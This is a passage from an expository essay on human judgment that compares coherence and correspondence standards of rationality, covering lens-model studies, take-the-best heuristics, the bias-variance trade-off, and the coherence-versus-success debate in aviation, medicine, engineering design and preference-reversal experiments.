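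Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, made the same comparison for 52 tasks without feedback. The model was more accurate in 42 of them, but its average advantage was only 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may have been no gain over them. For Einhorn's pathologists, whose judgments had no relation to survival, the difference was −0.01, so applying their policy more consistently didn't help.

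Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger advantage of 0.23 after correcting for measurement error. They appear to have subtracted the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39) from the models' corrected achievement (0.62). If they had used the judges' corrected achievement (0.45), the advantage would have been 0.17. The uncorrected advantage of 0.07 is a safer estimate of what an organisation would gain by replacing its judges with models of them.

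A model also needs somebody to measure the right cues. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study that Hammond used in 1955 to bring the lens model into clinical psychology. Ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the median correlation between their estimates and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47. The best weighted sum of four Rorschach cues did about as well, at 0.48. But when the clinicians could also read records of what the patients had said, the median correlation rose to 0.64. The four-cue formula couldn't use that information because nobody had turned it into a number.

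### Representative design

Psychologists know that they can't learn about people in general by studying an unusual group. Brunswik thought the same was true of situations. He wanted researchers to show participants cases sampled from the environment they want to draw conclusions about, and called this *representative design*.

Suppose two features of a slide are equally important for survival, and a pathologist looks only at one of them. Among real patients the features usually occur together, with a correlation of 0.8. Her knowledge, G, is then about 0.95, because the feature she uses carries most of the information in the one she ignores. If an experimenter invents slides on which the two features vary independently, perhaps to separate their effects, her G falls to about 0.71, although she is judging as before. The experimenter might conclude that she neglects important evidence, but this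 neglect hardly matters with real patients.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that 62% of the laboratory tasks had cues that didn't correlate with one another, but none of the field tasks did. Average achievement was about the same in the laboratory and the field, so the artificial tasks didn't make people look worse overall. They may still give a wrong picture of which cues people should use and how they learn to use them.

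Hammond tried to follow Brunswik's advice in his study of highway engineers. The highways were real, and his team took most of the facts about them from official records, so features such as lane width varied together as they do on actual roads. Few other researchers have done anything similar. It takes a lot of work, and researchers must first decide which population of situations they care about. A study of pathologists, for example, could sample from all patients with Hodgkin's disease or only from those whose slides are hard to read. Hammond admitted that he hadn't always used representative design himself, because he feared becoming "isolated and ostracized".

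### When there is no true value

Researchers can calculate achievement only when they can measure the true value, and for many important judgments they can't. In another early study, clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients responded to surgical anaesthesia. There was no objective record of the responses, so Hammond could only compare a physician's weights with a psychologist's. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond later noted that most studies using the lens model include only the judge's half of it. Such studies can show which cues a person uses and how consistently she uses them, but not whether she is right.

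Some researchers use an expert's opinion as the true value. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and their achievement of 0.62 was the correlation between their judgments and those of one other physician. This is much higher than Einhorn's −0.001, but Einhorn compared judgments with actual survival, while this study measured only agreement with a colleague. If the colleague was wrong, physicians who made the same mistake would still have scored well. Such a study is closer to measuring what Dunwoody called interpersonal coherence than correspondence.

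Even when researchers have a good true value to compare estimates with, a correlation captures only part of accuracy. It doesn't change if a judge adds the same amount to every estimate or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Ben, who expected an 88-minute journey to take 40 minutes, would have a perfect achievement of 1 if he always guessed the same fraction of the true time, even though every guess would be too short. A pathologist who overestimated every patient's survival by exactly a year would too. Researchers therefore also need to measure the size of the errors, for example with the average squared error.

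The weighted sum may also describe people's thinking poorly. Brunswik believed that people switch between cues, relying on one when another is missing, but such switching shows up as inconsistency in a regression with fixed weights. In 1964, Hammond and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to multiple regression. Hammond later called his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission", because the lens model does not require people to combine cues that way. Other researchers have since used the lens model to test simple heuristics, some of which ignore most of the cues.

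## The case for success in the environment: ecological rationality

A regression gives every cue a weight, but people often judge from only one or two cues. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig, Peter Todd and their colleagues think people are often right to do so. They study *heuristics*, simple rules that use only part of the available information, and they call a heuristic *ecologically rational* to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it. On their view, no rule is rational in every environment, and obeying the axioms isn't enough to make a choice rational.

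A baseball player running to catch a high ball could in principle work out where it will land from its speed, its spin and the wind. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe a simpler method. Players watch the ball and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This takes them to the right spot, but only if the ball is already high when they start. For a ball that has just left the bat, they need a slightly different rule.

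Arkes and colleagues set out a method for finding such matches between rules and environments. A researcher names a person's goal, lists the strategies available to that person, describes the structure of the environment, and works out when one strategy reaches the goal better than another. Suppose the goal is to predict which of a shop's customers have stopped buying. Experienced managers often assume that anyone who has bought nothing for nine months has stopped. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a much more elaborate statistical model that uses more of each customer's history.

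Arkes and colleagues also found little evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They report that a foraging animal can do best by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, and that in one study, economists with coherent beliefs were no more accurate about prostate screening than those with incoherent beliefs. They still value coherence where it serves a goal. A male fish that sees one rival beat a second, and the second beat a third, can infer that the first is stronger than the third and avoid a dangerous fight. Courts need consistency to treat defendants equally. In one study of 27 judges, law professors and other jurists, 45% found a defendant guilty when they read the DNA evidence as conditional probabilities, and 32% when they read the same evidence as counts of people.

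### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage published a famous set of axioms for rational choice in 1954, but he thought they applied only to what he called a "small world", where a person can list everything that might happen and what each of her options would then lead to. A lottery is a small world. Savage thought nobody could play chess or plan a picnic in this way, because a chess player can't examine all the possible games, and a picnicker can't foresee everything that might go wrong.

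Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, uses "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody knows, or could know, all the possible outcomes. He thinks most important decisions are like this. In his view, people are required to follow the axioms at most in small worlds, and elsewhere a researcher must show that a rule of logic or statistics suits the problem before calling a departure from it an error. Checking beliefs for coherence also takes time. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs, which at one second each would take about 156 eight-hour days (Arkes and colleagues mistakenly say more than six years).

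This is a strong argument against telling people to choose the best possible plan for their whole lives, but a much weaker one against the simple tests of coherence. If the picnicker thinks rain with thunder is more likely than rain, she has made a mistake, whether or not she foresaw the wasps or the closed road. The accuracy argument for coherence depends only on the events she has given probabilities to. Uncertainty makes it hard to choose among coherent probabilities, but it doesn't make incoherent ones any better.

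### Take-the-best

The most studied heuristic in this programme is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. It is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some quantity, such as which of two towns has more people. To use it, a person needs some yes-or-no cues and a rough idea of how good each one is. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct answers among the pairs where it gives an answer. If exactly one town has an airport in ten pairs, and that town is the larger one in nine of them, the airport cue has a validity of 0.9.

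| Cue | Validity | Ashby | Barton | Corley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 0.8 | no | yes | no |
| University | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
| Motorway | 0.6 | no | yes | yes |

To compare Barton with Corley, the person starts with the most valid cue, which is whether a town has an airport. Neither does, so she moves on to football. Barton has a team and Corley doesn't, so she stops and judges Barton larger. When she compares Ashby with Barton, only Ashby has an airport, so she stops at that cue and judges Ashby larger, even though the other three cues favour Barton.

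Across 20 studies, with tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, take-the-best was more accurate on average than multiple regression. Experienced decision theorists, asked by Gigerenzer's group to guess how it would do, had expected it to predict 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while regression used 7.7. Regression was better at fitting the cases the researchers had used to set its weights, but worse at predicting new ones. On the task of comparing city populations, take-the-best also beat a simple neural network and several other machine-learning methods of the time.

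### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method's estimates can vary with the sample of data it is given. Bias is the gap between the average estimate across many samples and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

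Suppose Emma has a new commute that takes 65 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If she estimates the average from her own trips, her estimate has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of trips. Frank ignores the data and always estimates 60 minutes, so his estimate has a squared bias of 25 and no variance. After one trip, Emma's expected squared error is 100 and Frank's is 25. Their errors are equal after four trips, and after ten trips hers has fallen to 10. Ignoring the data helps Frank only while data are scarce, and only because his fixed guess is reasonably close to the true average.

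The same thing happens with more complicated methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. The more bends they allowed, the better a curve fitted its sample, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) predicted the other days best. More flexible curves also fitted the random variation in the sample. In an artificial climate whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, although it could never match the true pattern exactly.

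Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. Most competing methods estimate these relationships, often inaccurately when they have few cases to learn from. But statisticians can also reduce variance by shrinking the weights in a regression towards zero, which adds some bias. The argument therefore supports accepting some bias to reduce variance when data are scarce and noisy, which both simple heuristics and sophisticated methods can do.

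### When one cue is enough

A *linear rule* adds up weighted cues and chooses the option with the higher total. Researchers have found three conditions under which choosing by the first cue that separates two options gives the same result as using a linear rule that puts the cues in the same order.

One condition is that each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the cues are yes-or-no, the later ones can never outweigh an earlier one. Ashby, with only the first cue, scores 8, while Barton, with the other three, scores 7. With equal weights, Barton would win by three to one.

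Another is *dominance*, which means that one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. *Cumulative dominance* is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that the same option is ahead in every running total. Suppose one pile has six dollar coins, four 50-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and a second has three dollar coins, five 50-cent coins and one ten-cent coin. The first pile doesn't dominate the second, which has more 50-cent coins. But the first has more dollar coins (6 against 3), more coins worth at least 50 cents (10 against 8) and more coins altogether (12 against 9). The first pile must therefore be worth more, and a person can know this from the order of the coins' values without knowing the values themselves.

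Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, checked how common these conditions are in 51 real data sets, from fields including medicine, sport and economics. The table gives the share of pairs in the median data set, first with the original numbers and then with each cue reduced to a yes-or-no answer.

| | Original cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 16% | 54% |
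| Cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| First deciding cue agrees with the linear rule | 85% | 96% |

Arkes and colleagues summarize this research by saying that at least one of the three conditions holds in 90% to 97% of comparisons. This makes the conditions sound more powerful than they are. Few of the fitted rules had weights that satisfied the first condition, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. The high figures depend on counting every pair in which the first deciding cue agreed with the full rule. That agreement is what the conditions were supposed to explain, and checking for it requires working out the full rule.

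The agreement is still useful to know about, because it means that a person who stops at the first deciding cue would seldom change her mind if she weighed the others too. In that sense, her quick judgments cohere with the ones she would make after a longer search.

Her judgments needn't be accurate, however, because the linear rule itself chose correctly in between 56% and 98% of pairs, depending on the data set. Şimşek had also shrunk the linear rule's weights to reduce variance, which made its accuracy harder to match. The one-cue rule usually came close but was not more accurate. In the median data set it had 96% of the linear rule's accuracy with the original cues, and about 100% with yes-or-no cues. It also took its order of cues from the linear rule, which a person in daily life couldn't do. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found, using 63 data sets, that learning simple heuristics from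 a few examples brings substantial progress.

Matching the best linear rule does not guarantee success with small samples either. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that re-estimates the value of each cue after taking account of the earlier ones. In an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the later ones, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than the other version, because its variance was higher. In another environment, where every cue was as closely related to the right answer as possible, take-the-best predicted more accurately.

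### Which heuristics are incoherent

If a person knows all the answers and the cues are yes-or-no, take-the-best will give her transitive judgments, even though it is often presented as a challenge to coherence. Each town's answers can be written as a number made of ones and zeros, starting with the most valid cue. Ashby is 1000, Barton is 0111 and Corley is 0011. Take-the-best always picks the town with the larger number, so its choices can't form a circle. A linear rule with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 makes the same judgments.

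Arkes and colleagues say that rules of this kind can lead to systematic intransitivity, and some variants do. One such variant skips any cue for which an answer is missing. Suppose Dover is 100, Farley is 011 and Elton is ?10, because the person doesn't know whether Elton has an airport. She judges Dover larger than Farley by the first cue, Farley larger than Elton by the third, and Elton larger than Dover by the second. If she treated the missing answer as a no, her judgments would be transitive.

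A threshold can also lead to circular judgments. In 1969 Amos Tversky studied a rule that moves on to the next cue when the difference on the most important one is small. The car buyer with circular preferences was using this rule, and it works the same way for judgments of size. Suppose someone judges which of two towns is larger by their number of bus routes, but compares the number of cinemas if the routes differ by two or fewer.

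| Town | Bus routes | Cinemas |
|---|---|---|
| Hale | 10 | 1 |
| Irby | 8 | 2 |
| Joyford | 6 | 3 |

She judges Irby larger than Hale and Joyford larger than Irby, both because of the cinemas. But Hale has four more bus routes than Joyford, so she judges Hale larger than Joyford. She ignored the small differences in bus routes in the first two comparisons, but together they are large enough to decide the third.

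A more cautious person might stop only when two cues favour the same town. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that this rule works well when she doesn't know which cues are best, and that many people use it when a problem is new. Yet it can rank towns in a circle even when every cue has a known yes-or-no answer. If the answers for three towns, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, are 001100, 100011 and 110000, the first town beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

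Circles like these are worse for beliefs about size than for preferences, because at least one of the three judgments must be false. But they don't necessarily make a person less accurate overall. Someone with circular judgments about three towns of different sizes gets one or two of the comparisons right, while someone with a coherent ranking can get anywhere from none to all three right.

### A trade-off between accuracy and coherence

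*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people with limited time and attention often have to give up some coherence to judge or choose well. Suppose a shopper carefully compares muesli and granola, then buys the muesli every week for several months without comparing them again. During that time, the muesli boxes get smaller and more expensive. One week she buys muesli out of habit, and the next week she compares again and buys granola, although neither product has changed since the week before. If her tastes haven't changed either, her two choices conflict. Another shopper spends little effort each week and always buys the higher-quality cereal, whatever it costs. His choices are consistent, but he keeps buying muesli long after it has become the worse deal.

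The paper generalizes from such cases. Someone with several strategies can pick one that suits the problem, but two strategies may give conflicting answers to the same question. Someone who takes in more information must choose what to attend to each time, which creates more chances for conflict. The psychologist Keith Stanovich used this sort of reasoning to explain why other animals often seem more coherent than humans, and the paper extends the point to plants, in which nobody has found credible evidence of incoherence.

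This must be reconciled with the proof that an incoherent forecast is always less accurate than some coherent one. The paper argues that the proof compares finished forecasts, not the methods that produce them. Clara would do better to correct her forecast, but a method that never produced incoherent forecasts might not serve her better, because it might ignore most of what she knows about the weather.

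The answer is correct but incomplete, because Clara can also use her richer method and then correct the result with a little arithmetic. This gives her both the method's accuracy and the guaranteed improvement. The trade-off is more serious when corrections take a lot of effort. The shopper could avoid the conflict by comparing the cereals carefully every week, but the choice isn't important enough to justify that effort. The paper also relies mainly on constructed examples. These give reasons to expect that some of the less coherent rules are more accurate, but they don't test how much accuracy the rules gain.

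### The dinner guest

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether anyone can test choices for coherence without knowing their purpose. Arkes and colleagues retell his example with a guest called Mr. Polite. When the fruit basket reaches him, only one apple is left, so he takes nothing and leaves it for someone else. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. His choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on whether there is a second apple. This breaks a standard axiom, which says that an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it.

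Nobody would call Mr. Polite irrational. A defender of the axiom can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so he hasn't reversed any preference. This reply preserves the axiom but concedes Sen's point that an observer can't test Mr. Polite's consistency "without referring to something external to choice behavior". She has to know that he cares about manners before she can tell which options are the same. The example shows that a test of coherence has to take account of a person's aims, but it doesn't show that Mr. Polite benefits from having incoherent aims.

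A similar problem affects tests of logic. Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug gave people the rule that an employee who works on the weekend gets a day off during the week, and asked which records they would check to see if anyone had broken it. Logically, only someone who worked on the weekend and got no day off breaks the rule. Among people who took the employee's side, 75% checked for that. Most of those who took the employer's side checked instead for people who had taken a day off *without* working on the weekend. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people were trying to avoid being cheated and had no interest in formal logic. But those on the employer's side may have understood the rule to mean that a day off has to be earned, in which case they checked the right records.

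### Success at what?

Judging people by success requires a goal, and the verdict can change with the goal. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison between 14 sophisticated investment models and the simple rule of dividing money equally among the available funds. Over seven investment problems, the simple rule came first on one measure of returns, second on how little trading it required, and fifth on a measure that compares returns with risk. Whether it was the best strategy depends on which of these an investor cares about. Polonioli's complaint about the many meanings of "correspondence" matters here because researchers who can choose the measure of success after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look rational.

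Anyone who judges reasoning by its success also has to say whose success they mean. Arkes and colleagues describe the case of an American doctor, Daniel Merenstein, who followed the evidence and explained the benefits and harms of prostate screening to a patient, who declined the test and later died of prostate cancer. The patient's family sued, and a jury found the doctor's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Merenstein then began recommending the test to all his male patients. This was a successful strategy for avoiding lawsuits, but he didn't think it was best for the patients.

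Even with an agreed goal, the success of take-the-best supports simplicity rather than incoherence. Both linear regression and take-the-best with complete yes-or-no cues produce transitive judgments, so comparing them can't show whether transitivity helps or hurts. To show that incoherence is harmless, researchers would need to compare people or rules that differ in coherence and are otherwise alike.

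Stanovich and his colleague Richard West based another objection on the finding that, on many standard reasoning problems, people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability are more likely to give the coherent answer. If the incoherent answers came from well-adapted heuristics, it would be odd for the most able reasoners to avoid them. Gigerenzer's side can reply that ability tests and reasoning problems are both small worlds, in which the experimenter supplies everything a person needs to know. Skill at such puzzles may not make someone good at choosing a heuristic for an uncertain situation, and Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that psychologists are far from fully understanding how people make that choice.

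## The case for keeping both standards

Hammond objected when psychologists judged people only by coherence, but he didn't want to replace it with accuracy. He came to think that the two standards complement each other. According to Dhami and Mumpower, he was guardedly optimistic in his 1996 book on social policy that policymakers could balance the two, and he thought this depended mainly on how people deal with error.

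Brunswik had shown that intuitive judgments are seldom exactly right but seldom far off, while analytical ones are often exactly right but occasionally very wrong. A shopper who guesses the cost of her groceries might say $60 when the true total is $64. If she adds up the prices on a calculator, she will usually get $64, but if she enters $2.50 as $250, she will get $311.50. Her guess is close enough to expose that mistake, and the calculator is more exact when she makes none, so she does best to use both.

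### The cognitive continuum

Hammond's *cognitive continuum theory* places all thinking on a line between pure intuition and pure analysis. Intuition is fast and automatic, and a person usually can't explain how she reached her answer. Analysis is slow and deliberate, and follows steps that she could defend. Hammond called everything in between *quasirational*. A doctor is thinking quasirationally when she studies a patient's blood results and also notices that he looks ill.

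Hammond thought the task largely determines where on the line a person's thinking falls. Tasks with a lot to see and hear encourage intuition, especially when time is short, while tasks presented as numbers and rules encourage analysis. He also predicted that people judge best when their way of thinking suits the task. In his study of highway engineers, he presented the roads through filmstrips, bar graphs and formulas to see how the format affected their thinking. Dhami and Mumpower cite this study and a later one as evidence that a good match improves achievement.

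The advice to match one's thinking to the task is useful only if a person can tell which kind of thinking suits the task before seeing the results. Hammond's theory helps most with tasks that clearly suit either intuition or analysis, but many important tasks involve both visual information and calculation. Dhami and Mumpower note that there is little research on quasirational thinking, which mixes intuition and analysis. There is some evidence that mixing helps. In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch combined managers' intuition with a statistical model in five forecasting tasks, and the combination repeatedly did better than either alone.

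### Pilots, doctors and engineers

Early airmail pilots followed railway tracks and judged height and distance by eye, from imperfect cues like those in the lens model. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) describes how instruments changed the job. Modern airline pilots may see nothing but cloud, and they read their position, height and course from displays that are very rarely wrong. Their main task is to check that the displays agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. Mosier calls coherence in the cockpit "a means to and a surrogate for correspondence".

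An accident near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows what can happen when this check fails. The pilots of an Airbus A320 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered −33, but the aircraft was in a different mode, where that setting means a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees would have meant about 800 feet per minute, so the plane descended roughly four times as fast as they intended. It hit a mountainside several miles short of the airport. The number looked right by itself, and the pilots could have discovered the error only by comparing the number with the mode or the rate of descent.

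Coherent displays don't guarantee a safe landing, though. Mosier points out that a truck could still be stalled on the runway. Instruments and controls can also fail, as in 1989, when a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics and its crew had to rely on intuition to control it. And pilots can imagine coherence that isn't there. In simulator studies, some pilots shut down an engine they thought was on fire and later remembered several warning signs that had never appeared.

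A treatment can fit everything doctors believe about a disease and still not work. Tape (2009), in *Coherence and correspondence in medicine*, calls this fit with accepted theory "coherence", which is closer to Dunwoody's interpersonal coherence than to agreement among one person's beliefs. His main example is atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically. Doctors can try to restore the normal rhythm or just slow the heart down. In theory, restoring the rhythm is better because it should help the heart pump blood and prevent the clots that cause strokes.

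The AFFIRM trial, published in 2002, randomly assigned 4,060 patients to one strategy or the other. Restoring the rhythm had no clear advantage. The two groups had similar rates of stroke, and the patients whose doctors tried to restore the rhythm had more hospital stays and drug side effects. Some cardiologists still preferred to restore it. Tape thinks the dispute continued because the two sides were using different standards of truth without realizing it.

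This explanation is too simple. An editorial published with the trial pointed out that most of the patients had had fibrillation before, so the result might not apply to a first episode. This objection concerns accuracy, and researchers can test it. In 2008 they tested a similar objection in patients who also had heart failure, expecting them to benefit more from a normal rhythm, but restoring it again failed to help. Tape was writing in 2009, and trials of other treatments or patients could come out differently.

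Tape wants doctors to keep using theory because it helps them decide what to test. Researchers found an abnormal protein in the tumour cells of people with one kind of leukaemia, developed the drug imatinib to block it, and then showed in trials that patients improved strikingly. They would have been very unlikely to find the drug by trying chemicals at random.

Engineers often have to choose a design before they can know how well it works. Testing whether an office chair will survive 10,000 hours of use takes more than a year of continuous sitting, and even good sales may be due to advertising rather than the design. Katsikopoulos (2009), in *Coherence and correspondence in engineering design*, argues that some engineers therefore use coherence as a substitute for success. They favour multi-attribute utility theory, which gives each design a single number based on its durability, comfort,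 cost and other attributes. The number doesn't depend on which other designs are available, so the resulting choices are coherent.

Stuart Pugh, a British engineer, proposed a less coherent method. A group of experts compares each design with a benchmark, such as an existing chair, and marks the design as better, worse or equal on each attribute. Pugh told them not to add up the marks. If a new chair is less durable than the benchmark, the experts try to improve the chair or invent another. They then choose a new benchmark and repeat the comparison. The final choice can depend on the first benchmark, even if nobody would choose that benchmark.

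Katsikopoulos and a colleague cited a 1989 report on American industry's decline relative to Japan's to argue that methods like Pugh's had led to better, cheaper products in less time. This evidence is weak because the two countries' industries differed in much more than their design methods. A computer simulation gives a clearer comparison. Pugh's method produced more profitable designs than a weighted sum of attributes when the simulated designers could invent new designs along the way, but the two methods did equally well when the designers couldn't. The advantage therefore came from inventing designs, and there is no sign that depending on the benchmark helped. Engineers could use Pugh's method to generate designs and a coherent method to choose among them.

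### Judging coherence by its results

Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, ask why anyone should accept rules of coherence in the first place. Philosophers often defend such rules by showing that they fit well with people's other considered judgments. Schurz and Hertwig reply that opposite rules can pass this test. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can argue that her method has worked so far and will therefore keep working. Someone who expects the future to be unlike the past can argue that his method has always failed so far and will therefore start to work. Each position supports itself, so Schurz and Hertwig would compare how well the two methods predict. They propose a measure for this:

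Cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

*Applicability* is the share of the intended questions that a method answers. *Ecological validity* is the average score of its answers, where each answer gets the highest possible score minus a penalty for error. If tomorrow's temperature could be anywhere from −20 to 40 °C, a perfect forecast might score 60 points, and one that was 3 degrees off would score 57.

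Suppose Grace wants to predict which of her 100 colleagues will be in the office on Friday, and scores 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. She knows that ten of them will be abroad, so she can deduce that those ten won't come in. She also has a rule of thumb that people do the same as they did last Friday. She remembers what 90 colleagues did that day, including the ten who will be abroad. The rule is right for 72 of the 90, but it is wrong about two of the travellers, who came in last Friday before they left.

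| Method | Answers | Right | Validity | Applicability | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rule of thumb alone | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Rule of thumb, corrected by logic | 90 | 74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Tossing a coin | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Logic never gives a wrong answer here, but it answers few questions. Schurz and Hertwig think this is true of deduction in general, because rules without exceptions are rare outside mathematics. Grace can still use logic to check her predictions. If she predicts that a colleague will be in the office while knowing that he will be abroad, her beliefs conflict, and fixing such conflicts gives her two more right answers. On this account, coherence is valuable because it leads to those two answers, and it would have no value where it improved nothing.

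The coin beats logic because this score gives no more credit for leaving a question unanswered than for getting it wrong. That makes it a very bad way to choose a method for identifying edible mushrooms. Schurz and Hertwig also mention a score based on a method's advantage over guessing. In a simple version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and no answer earns 0. Logic then scores 0.10, the coin 0, and the corrected rule of thumb 0.58. For mushrooms, though, a wrong answer should lose far more than a right one earns. Schurz and Hertwig accept that the details of the score depend on the task and that intuition can play a part in choosing them.

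The same trade-off arises with rules that have exceptions. Suppose 95% of birds can fly. A cautious reasoner concludes almost nothing else. A bolder one assumes that a bird's sex makes no difference and concludes that 95% of male birds can fly. The boldest also concludes that 95% of things that can't fly aren't birds. That last conclusion is safe in a field full of stones, but badly wrong in an aviary with 100 birds and one tortoise, where five of the six animals that can't fly are birds. Schurz and Hertwig therefore expect people to need several methods, each suited to different conditions.

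### When the standards conflict

Using both standards is easy when they lead to the same judgment. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, describes a study by Adam and Reyna in which the same experts on sexually transmitted infections did well on tests of accuracy and badly on tests of coherence. Adam and Reyna concluded that each standard captures a distinct aspect of rationality. But a patient choosing between a more accurate expert and a more coherent one would still need to know whose advice to follow. In engineering design, Evans, Foster and Katsikopoulos (2009), in *Coherence and correspondence in engineering design evaluations*, found no consensus among instructors and practitioners about which approach would work better.

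The best answer, as with the trick coin, is that incoherence shows something is wrong and the evidence shows what to change. Dunwoody borrows an argument from philosophy that reality doesn't contradict itself, so a set of entirely true beliefs would be coherent. Imagine a cardiologist in 2009 who accepts the trials but still believes restoring the normal rhythm helps his patients live longer. He could make his beliefs coherent by rejecting either the trials or the theory. The trials measured what happened to patients, so he should give up the theory unless he has good reason to think his own patients are different.

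When outcomes come too late to be useful, people have to rely on coherence instead. A pilot in cloud can't look for the mountain, so she checks whether her instruments agree, which works as long as they are reliable. Katsikopoulos adds that success takes priority in engineering and coherence in mathematics. For public policy, he cites Hammond's view that a mixture may be best.

This is workable advice about facts, but it doesn't treat the two standards as equals. Under it, the aim outside mathematics is accuracy or success, and coherence is a way to find errors or a substitute for results that nobody has yet. Someone who believes that coherence matters in itself would want more.

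Policy is harder because people also disagree about what to aim for. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an armed suspect, and opponents said the bullets caused worse injuries. Dhami and Mumpower describe how Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers told them that stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders mattered. Hammond and Adelman then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on these three criteria, weighted them equally, and found a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people. The police and the city council accepted it.

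Firing the bullets could test the experts' ratings, but it could not show that the three aims deserved equal weight. A council that cared more about bystanders might have accepted the same ratings, applied its own weights just as consistently, and chosen a different bullet.

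## Does incoherence cost people anything?

The car buyer with circular preferences loses $30 only if a dealer makes her three offers in the right order and she doesn't foresee the result. Arkes and colleagues wanted to know whether real people suffer such losses, so they searched the published research on the main rules of coherence.

The first search found 107 articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity. None described a person who kept losing money because of circular preferences among three or more options. The second search concerned the rule that people's preferences shouldn't depend on how a researcher asks about them. It found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether breaking the rule cost anything. A further 200 publications dealt with choices that change when someone adds an irrelevant option, and none showed a cost.

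They found 11 articles by keyword on framing effects, in which people react differently to two descriptions of the same facts. They also went through the relevant studies in a 1998 review and 237 later articles that cited it. Only some negotiation experiments came close to measuring a cost, because the business students in them could get a better course grade by reaching more agreements. Students usually reached fewer agreements when the experimenter described the outcomes as losses, but this description could also lead to higher combined profits.

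In October 2011, one of the three researchers also asked the roughly 1,000 members of a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The members suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, participants placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real money in 1983.

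These numbers mostly reflect how few researchers have looked for a cost, so they are weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless than they seem. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that many researchers thought the costs too obvious to test, while others may have found no cost and had trouble publishing the result. The four studies that measured a cost are more informative than the hundreds of others.

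### Exploiting a preference reversal

All four studies concern *preference reversals*, in which a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the option she rejected. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about two bets:

- **The safer bet** gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot** gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

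On average, the safer bet pays $3.86 and the long shot $3.85. Many people preferred to play the safer bet but set a higher price for the long shot.

Suppose Helen does this with two similar lottery tickets, pricing the safer one at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader sells her the long shot for $5. He then offers to swap it for the safer ticket, and she agrees because she prefers that one. Finally, he buys the safer ticket from her for $3. She now has no ticket and $2 less than she started with, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this kind of riskless profit *arbitrage*.

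The trader's first step works only if Helen would pay $5 for the long shot, but Arkes and colleagues describe $5 as the lowest price at which she would sell it. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so some real people with reversed preferences would turn down the first trade.

When experimenters did exploit people in this way, the reversals mostly disappeared. In a 2003 study by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the reversal rate began at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. In a 1990 study by Chu and Chu, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a 2007 study by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. The exception is a 1985 study by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, in which reversals were already rare. Arbitrage reduced their average cost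 by 39% but didn't make them less common.

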